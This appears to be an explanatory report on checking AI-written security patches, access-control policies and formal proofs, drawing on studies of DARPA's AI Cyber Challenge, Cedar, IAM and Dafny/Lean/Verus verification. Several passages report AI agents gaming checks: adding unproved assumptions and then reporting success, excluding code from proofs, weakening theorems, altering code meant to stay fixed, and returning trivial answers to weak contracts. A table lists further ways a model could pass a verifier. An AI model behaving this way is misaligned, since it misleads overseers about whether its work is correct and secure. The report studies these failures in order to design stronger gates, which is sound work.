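Wrong patches often passed automatic checks in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, tested two simple patching agents on its problems. Experts judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent to be wrong, although all of them had passed every automatic check. Some patches stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of iterations instead of fixing its cause. Among the finalists' own systems, two of the more accurate ones got 16% and 21%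 of their patches wrong.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) brought the check closer to a real counterexample search. One agent writes an exploit, another patches the program, and the first then attacks the patched version. Every exploit that works becomes a permanent test. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. After further repairs, it succeeded again in 37% to 53% of the runs that continued.

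One of their examples is a real case of the commonprefix mistake. In 2016, developers of the Java library plexus-utils added a check to keep extracted files inside a target folder, but the check treated a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" as part of "target". The developers did not fix this for more than nine years.

The repeated attacks improved the patches. On hidden exploits that the official repair blocks, the average share blocked rose from 78.1% with a single repair attempt to 84.7%. On exploits that the official repair misses, it rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. Iranmanesh and colleagues stress that an attacker's failure to find more exploits shows only that a limited search failed. Their system also restores any exploit file that the patching agent changes, and gives no credit when an exploit fails to run properly. Both precautions would suit any gate that relies on tests.

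### How often do model reviewers miss?

Most studies test model reviewers on mathematics, not security, but the error rates are high enough to be a concern. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In another study, a verifier's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. A gate might therefore miss more flaws after an upgrade to the model that writes the edits.

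Adding reviewers helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in the survey found that the votes of nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

A majority vote can even make the accepted edits worse. Suppose that 80% of reviewers wrongly accept each of 40% of the bad edits, no reviewer accepts the other bad edits, and 90% accept each good edit. A single reviewer then accepts 32% of bad edits and 90% of good ones, while a majority vote among many reviewers accepts 40% of bad edits and 100% of good ones. The vote increases the number of bad edits accepted by a quarter and the number of good edits accepted by only a ninth, so a smaller share of the accepted edits is good. Iyengar found this effect with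 real judges on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Patching systems in use

Companies that deploy patching agents still rely on people to approve the patches. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. According to SecurityWeek, as one check, CodeMender uses a language model to compare the original and modified code for regressions, and people reviewed every patch before submission.

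In July 2026, Google added CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for finding bugs in open-source software. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that CodeMender confirms that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. It covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++, where a crash gives a clear signal. Google's engineers review the proposed patches during the trial period.

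OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes security engineers from the firm Trail of Bits working full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects, where they have merged dozens of patches. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false alarms in vulnerability detection fell by more than half during testing. Neither the drop in false alarms nor the number of merged patches shows how often a bad patch gets through.

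In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. Only 26.0% of attempts fully fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved, according to Wheeler's guide for developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Some patches passed the tests by adding fragile guards but left the underlying flaw in place.

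Trail of Bits disputed the study because some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. Its own review found that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied exploit. The misleading prompts probably lowered the study's 26.0% figure, which also covers a slightly different set of patches. But a gate that only replayed the exploit would have accepted the 86%. If the 26.0% is even roughly right, most of those accepted patches would still have been flawed.

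## Can access-control policies be certified in full?

A solver can fully certify an access-control policy if the policy's language is simple enough. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the clearest example. For any two Cedar policies, a tool can decide whether the new one allows any request that the old one refused, and return an example if it does. This gives a gate an exact test for weakening. But the test covers only the policy, not the program that relies on it, and a certified policy can still grant unintended access if its requirements are wrong.

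### Weakening as set inclusion

An access-control policy decides who may do what to which resource. In Cedar, permit rules grant access and forbid rules take it away. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, illustrate the language with TinyTodo, an app for shared to-do lists. Two of its rules, slightly simplified, are:

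```
permit(principal,
       action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
       resource);

forbid(principal in Team::"interns",
       action == Action::"CreateList",
       resource);
```

The first rule lets every user create lists and see which lists they own. The second stops interns from creating lists.

Let A(P) be the set of requests that policy P allows. An edit from P to P′ grants no new access when

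A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

This is the input-by-input sense of "never weaker", with refusal as the safe result. It therefore holds along a whole chain of edits, so if every edit passes, A(Pₙ) ⊆ A(P₀).

Suppose a language model deletes the forbid rule while tidying the policy. The solver searches for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses, and might find one in which Aaron, an intern, creates a list. The counterexample includes the data that the result depends on, here Aaron's membership of the interns team. The search covers every set of users, teams and lists that fits the app's schema, which declares the types of users, resources and actions. An edit that passes therefore stays safe when new people join.

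Readers can easily misjudge a policy edit. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's comparison tool labels the new version "more permissive".

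The inclusion check does not limit how much access an edit can remove. If a model merged the two TinyTodo rules into one that denied interns both actions, interns could no longer see their own lists, but the edit would pass. A later edit that restored their access would fail, because it would allow more than the version before it. A gate that only compares neighbouring versions therefore lets edits remove permissions but blocks edits that restore them unless a person approves.

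The test also misses the removal of redundant forbid rules, just as a safety property misses the removal of redundant guards. For example, if only permanent staff may create lists, an edit that deletes a rule forbidding interns from creating them passes. If someone later proposes letting everyone create lists, the gate will report new access, but a reviewer who approves the change may not notice that interns gain access too.

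### Why the answer can be exact

Rice's theorem rules out an exact verifier for ordinary programs, but the policy language Cedar has no general loops and its rules have no side effects. Its symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles numbers, text and sets. Cutler and colleagues designed the translation to be sound, complete and decidable, so comparing policies this way produces no misses and no false alarms. In tests on three example apps, encoding and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average.

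Nested teams were difficult to handle. A team can belong to another team, but never to itself, even indirectly. Without that restriction, the solver could return a false counterexample in which two teams belong to each other. Encoding the restriction for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, so the compiler encodes it only for the users, teams and resources that the policies refer to. This is enough because a policy without loops can examine only finitely many of them.

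More expressive languages lose this exactness. Rego, a popular alternative, is based on Datalog, and no procedure can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports that the compiler has been proved sound and complete in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The proof is about a model of Cedar, but apps run a separate engine written in Rust. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) say in *How We Built Cedar* that they test the engine against the model on millions of random inputs. Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, and testing revealed 21 more. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that this approach changes what must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust.

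If a rule causes an error when it runs, Cedar ignores that rule. This is safe for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule may let a request through, so a misspelt attribute name could silently disable a guard. Cedar's validator catches this kind of mistake by checking policies against the schema. According to Cedar's documentation, the symbolic compiler assumes that policies have already passed this check. The app must also supply data that is true and fits the schema. A policy check would not detect that the app had left Aaron off the list of interns.

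### A target with a floor and a ceiling

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a loop in which a language model writes Cedar policies and Cedar's tools check them against a fixed target. The target consists of floors, which contain requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. If L is everything in the floors and U is everything within the ceilings, an acceptable policy satisfies

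L ⊆ A(P) ⊆ U.

A policy that refuses every request now fails unless the floors are empty. An edit can restore lost access if it stays within the ceilings. As long as the target stays the same, every accepted version lies between L and U, no matter how many edits are made.

AutoCedar builds the target from requirements in ordinary language. A model translates each requirement into a short Cedar condition, and a person or another model approves or rejects it. Software then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings, which the model that writes the policy cannot change.

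In one example, a musician shares an album with her band and her producer, who may download any track that is not under embargo. The model's first policy passed every check, so Vatsa and colleagues deleted its embargo rule by hand to demonstrate a failure. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

AutoCedar turns such a failure into a repair packet, which gives the failed check, the counterexample and the direction of the repair. Here the direction was to tighten the policy, because it allowed a request outside a ceiling. If a policy refuses a request in a floor, the direction is to loosen it. Some targets also require the policy to allow at least one request from a group, and if it refuses them all, the direction is to expand it.

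Vatsa and colleagues tested the loop on CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that each supply a schema and a target. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved every task, averaging 1.67 and 2.51 attempts respectively. Another experiment varied the information GPT-5.5 received on 100 of the tasks.

| Information given to the model | Attempts | Tasks solved | Average violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema | One | 85 | 15.58 |
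| Target added | One | 84 | 0.27 |
| Cedar's own error messages | Several | 94 | 0.10 |
| Full repair packets | Several | 100 | 0 |

Seeing the target brought the failed policies much closer to passing but did not increase the number that passed. Some of the later rise to 94 may come from extra attempts, since no condition allowed retries without feedback. The rise from 94 to 100 is better evidence for the repair packets, because both conditions allowed retries. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p ≈ 0.03).

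The perfect score does not show that the loop will always succeed. Vatsa and colleagues stress that a language model, unlike a classical generator, may repeat an earlier mistake. AutoCedar alerts the model when it is repeating mistakes but cannot prevent it from doing so. By default, the loop stops after 20 failed attempts and returns no policy.

When AutoCedar calculates the target itself, a policy that joins all the floors always meets it, and each floor is a valid permit rule. A gate could therefore guarantee success in this case by falling back on that policy whenever the model ran out of attempts. The fallback may fail on CedarBench, because a supplied target can require access that no floor contains.

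### Certified policies that are still wrong

If joining the floors is enough, the hard part is getting the target right. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 cases, comparing each policy with a reference hidden from the system. The model, GPT-6-Luna, received the requirements and the correct schema. AutoCedar completed 197 runs, and all 197 policies met their targets, but only 178 allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. When the same model wrote policies without AutoCedar, 132 of 200 matched.

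All 19 mismatches came from errors in the target. In 16 cases a floor required access that the reference policy denied, in two a ceiling excluded access that the reference allowed, and in one both happened. A policy that meets a faulty floor must grant the unwanted access, so at least 17 of the 197 certified policies, about 9%, were too permissive, and the verifier would have rejected any correction. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with people reviewing the targets, so how many of these errors a person would catch is unknown.

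The schema can also introduce mistakes that no later check detects. In the album example, a schema might record only that a user has the role "band member". The download rule would then admit members of any band, and the policy could still pass every check. The model avoided this by linking each album to a particular band and its members.

AutoCedar also does not check actions that the requirements never mention. If the requirements cover only downloading and streaming, and the model adds a rule that lets everyone delete tracks, no check against the target rejects the rule. Comparing the new policy with the previous version would show that the rule grants new access, so a gate has reason to use both checks.

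AutoCedar's results on real requirements documents are encouraging but incomplete. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 test requests from documents about course registration, conference reviewing and health records. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly.

AWS already uses a similar loop to turn administrators' descriptions into Cedar policies for AI agents. It checks for general faults, such as a rule that allows every request or one whose conditions contradict each other. These checks would not catch a model writing a refund limit of $5,000 when the administrator asked for $500.

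### Amazon's check for new access

AWS offers an inclusion test for the policies that control access to its cloud services. These policies use an older language than Cedar, called IAM after AWS's Identity and Access Management service. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes a function that takes an existing policy and an updated one, and returns PASS if the update allows no new access or FAIL if it might.

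AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates the check on a policy that lets users start and stop only the virtual servers labelled as theirs. An edit removes the ownership condition, and the check fails. Teams can run the check automatically on every proposed change before deploying it.

Teams can also compare each new policy with a fixed reference policy instead of the previous version. The new policy passes only if it allows nothing that the reference doesn't. A typical reference allows everything except a few dangerous permissions, such as changing the access rules of a sensitive storage folder. This avoids blocking harmless increases in access, but it catches only the dangerous permissions that the team listed.

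AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes how the tool translates policies into logic and runs several solvers. In the rare cases where it cannot reach a full answer, it fails the edit. AWS says that a pass gives "a high degree of assurance" and that the tool tries to minimise misses, which is a weaker claim than the proof for Cedar. A failed check identifies the responsible statements one at a time, whereas Cedar's solver can produce a concrete request.

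The tool also analyses only the policies it receives, so it cannot determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. AWS adds in its guide to sample reference policies that the checks do not cover every relationship between actions and conditions, which can cause false alarms.

Checking one policy at a time could also miss a weakening. Suppose one policy allows a user to read every file, another forbids reading the payroll files, and an edit removes the prohibition from the second policy. The edited policy allows nothing that its old version didn't, so the check should pass, yet the user can now read the payroll files. Comparing complete sets of policies, as Cedar's tools can, would reveal the change.

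### What does not carry over to ordinary code

A Cedar policy only allows or refuses requests, so the set A(P) of requests it allows fully describes its behavior. Ordinary code also writes files, sends messages and protects secret data, and an edit can weaken security in any of these areas without changing which requests succeed.

A certified policy also works only if the program checks requests against it. In TinyTodo, the code for reading a list calls Cedar's authorizer and stops if the authorizer denies the request. If a language model deletes that call, the policy is unchanged and still passes every check. Moving the rules into Cedar makes the code easier to protect, because a short, unchanging call replaces a complicated set of conditions. The gate then has to ensure that every sensitive operation goes through that call.

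The program must also describe the request accurately. Suppose the download service used a Cedar rule that allowed any path beginning with "/srv/files/". The path "/srv/files/../../etc/passwd" matches the rule, so Cedar would correctly allow it, and the program would open the password file. The service still needs code like guard B to work out where a path leads before it sends the request to Cedar, and a policy solver cannot verify that code.

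## Can ordinary code carry a machine-checked proof through every edit?

Ordinary code can carry a machine-checked proof through every edit if its specification is a formal contract that the model cannot change and the gate reruns the proof checker each time. Language models now write the necessary proofs for many short programs and some whole repositories. But they also find ways to pass the checker without proving what the task required, and some edits need a new contract, which no checker can approve.

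### A contract that keeps guard B in place

Here is the download function with a contract in Dafny, without guard A and with some declarations left out:

```dafny
method {:extern} ReadFile(path: string) returns (data: string)
  requires Inside(ROOT, path)

method Download(name: string) returns (r: Response)
{
  var path := Resolve(ROOT, name);
  if !Inside(ROOT, path) {            // guard B
    return Refused;
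  }
  var data := ReadFile(path);
  return Found(data);
}
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, so any code that calls ReadFile must first establish that the path is inside the root. Guard B does this, because execution gets past it only when Inside(ROOT, path) is true. If a model deletes guard B, Dafny can no longer prove the precondition and rejects the program. The precondition also applies if someone later adds a preview function that calls ReadFile, even though the contract doesn't mention previews.

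The word "extern" marks ReadFile as outside code that Dafny does not check. The proof therefore assumes that ReadFile and Resolve work as described, that nobody swaps links between the two calls, and that no other code opens files directly.

Dafny turns the code and contracts into formulas for an SMT solver, and programmers add loop invariants and other annotations to help the proof go through. Verus does much the same for Rust. In Lean, the programmer states a theorem about the function and supplies the proof.

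### How often do models produce a checked proof?

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could write code and prove that it met a formal specification. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and each model usually had five attempts. Between them, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

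Results in Dafny have since improved. *AxDafny* (2026) reports proofs for 92.7% of the programs in DafnyBench, where the code already exists and the model adds only annotations. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on the verifier's error reports. The models' success rate on held-out DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

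Most attempts at harder problems still fail. On the competitive-programming tasks in *VeriContest* (2026), the strongest model wrote correct Rust code 97.51% of the time but a valid Verus proof only 13.82% of the time. When it also had to write the specification, it completed 6.76% of the tasks.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean repositories adapted from real projects. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrote the code and proved every specification in 27 of them within 90 minutes. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but even one unproved specification can leave a serious flaw undetected.

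Supervised projects have gone much further. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada language. AI agents wrote almost all of its 77,700 lines, and the prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Three of the components took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For most of the code, though, the proofs rule out only run-time errors such as buffer overflows, and do not show that the code computes the right result. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the verification language F*, reports that agents wrote a verified garbage collector for OCaml with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof.

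Smaller models may make repeated proving affordable. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that solved 49% of proof tasks from real Rust systems, where files average 947 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54% but cost about 50 times as much.

A proof may also be about something other than the code that runs. One of Ma and colleagues' benchmarks pairs bug reports from Python projects with small verifiable models of the required behaviour. Their agent verified 100% of the held-out models, but when it also had to repair the real repositories, only 72.5% of its patches passed the projects' tests.

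### What happens to the proof when the code changes?

An edit can break a proof without changing what the program does. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) refactored small Lean programs, proved that each new version behaved identically, and then rechecked the old proof. When the refactoring moved code into a helper function, only 4.3% of the proofs supplied with the benchmark still passed, along with 13% to 27% of the proofs written by three specialised proving models.

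Changing a single name in the proof fixed 51 of the 54 eligible failures among the supplied proofs and 58 of the 85 among the models' proofs. A gate would therefore frequently raise false alarms on harmless refactorings, but a model could often repair the proof quickly.

New features can require new ideas in the proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector whose proof relied on older objects never pointing to younger ones. Support for updatable data made such pointers possible, and a supervised coding agent helped repair the proofs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent that fixes bugs in compilers and updates the correctness proofs when a fix changes verified code.

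There is little evidence on long edit chains, and Ye and colleagues leave maintenance tasks to future work. The closest case, a cautionary one, is *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* by Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026). They used ChatGPT to help complete proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, about a controller for two water tanks. The work went through 59 distinct states, 23 of them stable, and ended with a build that Isabelle accepted in full.

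An audit then compared the result with the 100 original definitions and theorems, and found that 16 had changed in substance. Some changes were necessary, such as filling in a missing definition, but others weakened the result. The original safety requirement was that the water stay below the tank's capacity, but the revised one allowed the water to reach it. The main theorem was supposed to prove four requirements, but it now assumed three of them. Isabelle correctly accepted every stable version, because it checks whether proofs are valid, not whether the theorems still match the original ones.

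### Passing the checker without doing the work

The table shows how a model could get an insecure or useless download function past Dafny.

| Change | In the download function | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Add an assumption | Replace guard B with "assume Inside(ROOT, path)" | A search for assumptions |
| Weaken the contract | Delete ReadFile's precondition | A comparison with the approved contract |
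| Weaken a definition | Make Inside true for every path | A comparison of every definition the contract uses |
| Change the code to make the proof easier | Refuse every request | Tests of ordinary downloads |

Philipp saw an agent use the first method. When it could not prove parts of an encryption component, it added statements telling the prover to assume those parts were correct, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof. Some code, such as network access, has to stay outside the proof, so exclusions cannot be banned completely. A gate could instead keep a list of approved exclusions and reject any addition.

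Proofs written in good faith may also contain assumptions. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a linked list in Verus and reduced the number of assumptions from 75 to 11. Verus reported 45 items verified and no errors, even though the remaining 11 assumptions were unproved. A gate therefore has to count assumptions as well as errors. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and Ye and colleagues' grader rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside an approved list.

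Models sometimes change the code when they should change only the proof. In an example from *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), a model that was supposed to add annotations to a sorting routine changed the starting value of a variable from a + 1 to a. DafnyPro catches this by removing the annotations from the new version and checking that the remaining code is identical to the original. This works when a step is supposed to repair only the proof. An edit that adds a feature has to change the code, so the gate must compare the specification instead. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from each submission and require an exact match.

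A contract can also be empty from the start. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier code-generation system with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. The omission wasn't cheating, since the example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either.

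Vempaty and colleagues propose rejecting any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separate definition. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds, but it can reject a good postcondition written directly in the code, and it accepts a reference to a useless definition. Every program in their system passes this check, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

Training can make models better at exploiting weak contracts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a model rewarded for passing the Dafny verifier. The model's average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58 out of 1, but some solutions were trivial. One contract required only that the answer be at least zero, so the model returned 0. After Tan filtered out weak and easy tasks, the score in a new run peaked at 0.25.

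### Keeping the specification out of the model's reach

The simplest protection is to prevent the model from submitting a changed specification. Ye and colleagues mark the regions an agent may edit, copy only those regions into a fresh version of the repository, and run the checker there. Even so, of the specifications GPT-5.5 failed to prove, 14% failed because the grader rejected its attempts as cheating. Among other things, the grader checks for misuse of a Lean feature that attaches separate executable code to a definition, which can make the program run something other than what the proof describes.

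Woodcock and colleagues rebuilt their project with a tool called CAPRI, which accepts a new version R′ of a repository R under an edit contract C only if

Build(R′) ∧ Conforms(R, R′, C).

The first condition means that Isabelle accepts the proofs. The second means that the edit changed only what C permits, such as the body of one proof. As a test, the researchers replaced a theorem with a trivial one, which Isabelle accepted and CAPRI rejected. Under these rules they completed all ten original proof tasks, but they still have to connect the result to the controller's step-by-step operation.

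A contract's meaning depends on other definitions, so protecting its text is not enough. If an edit made Inside compare paths character by character, ReadFile's contract would look the same but would admit "/srv/files-private". *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem in Lean. Its tool records a reviewer's approval with a fingerprint of the statement and every definition it uses within the project. If any of these changes and Lean cannot confirm that the new version is equivalent, the approval lapses. A team can also lock a statement or definition, and in 344 runs with an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through.

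Frequent requests for review would tempt people to approve without looking. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 approvals across successive revisions of Lean's mathematics library, and the tool sent back only 118 for review. Every method that compared source text either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many approvals as the tool did.

### When an edit needs a new specification

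Some edits cannot keep the old specification. If the team makes /srv/shared a second permitted folder, someone has to change the definition of Inside, and the proof then shows only that the code obeys the new definition. Suppose φ₁ is the old specification and φ₂ the new one. Later versions are guaranteed to satisfy φ₁ only if

φ₂ ⇒ φ₁.

A gate can run the verifier on this implication and accept the change without review if the proof succeeds. It would then accept a definition of Inside that permits fewer paths. The shared folder fails the test, so it needs a person's approval. The reviewer can concentrate on one short definition, which is much less work than reading the code and its proof.

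The reviewer should not rely on the model that proposed the change. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The code passed every proof because no specification stated the correct order. The initial handshake also worked. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both code and tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

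New features can also need new specifications. ReadFile's precondition, for example, does not restrict an edit that lets users delete files. Automatically written specifications may help fill such gaps. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow that wrote specifications for three existing codebases, proved more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But the number of theorems does not show how many important defences they cover.

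### Types that only a check can produce

An ordinary compiler can enforce part of the same protection without any proofs. The idea is to create a type of value that only the checking function can produce, and to make the dangerous operation accept nothing else. In Rust:

```rust
mod files {
    pub struct SafePath(PathBuf);     // only this module can create one
    pub fn check(name: &str) -> Option<SafePath> { /* guard B */ }
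    pub fn read(path: &SafePath) -> io::Result<Vec<u8>> { /* read it */ }
}

fn download(name: &str) -> Option<Vec<u8>> {
    let path = files::check(name)?;
    files::read(&path).ok()
}
```

If a model deletes the call to `check`, the code has no `SafePath` to pass to `read`, so it does not compile. A sign-in check can work the same way if `read` also requires a value that only a successful sign-in creates.

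Google uses this pattern against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a malicious script in a web page. Its SafeHtml type represents text that is safe to insert into a page, and programmers normally create it through functions that neutralise dangerous content. In 2020, Chrome added a related feature for JavaScript called Trusted Types, which rejects ordinary text in certain risky operations on websites that turn it on. Google's use of the pattern shows that it is practical for large teams, but doesn't show how many harmful edits it has prevented.

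The compiler checks only that the code calls the function, not that the function works. The gate therefore has to lock the module and forbid reading files any other way, such as through Rust's standard library. The types also do not preserve guard A or the log of refused requests, since the program compiles without either.

A team could combine the two methods by proving `check` correct in Verus and using types to force the rest of the program through it. Most edits would then need only an ordinary compiler and a search for forbidden file operations, and only the rare edits to one small module could break the proof.
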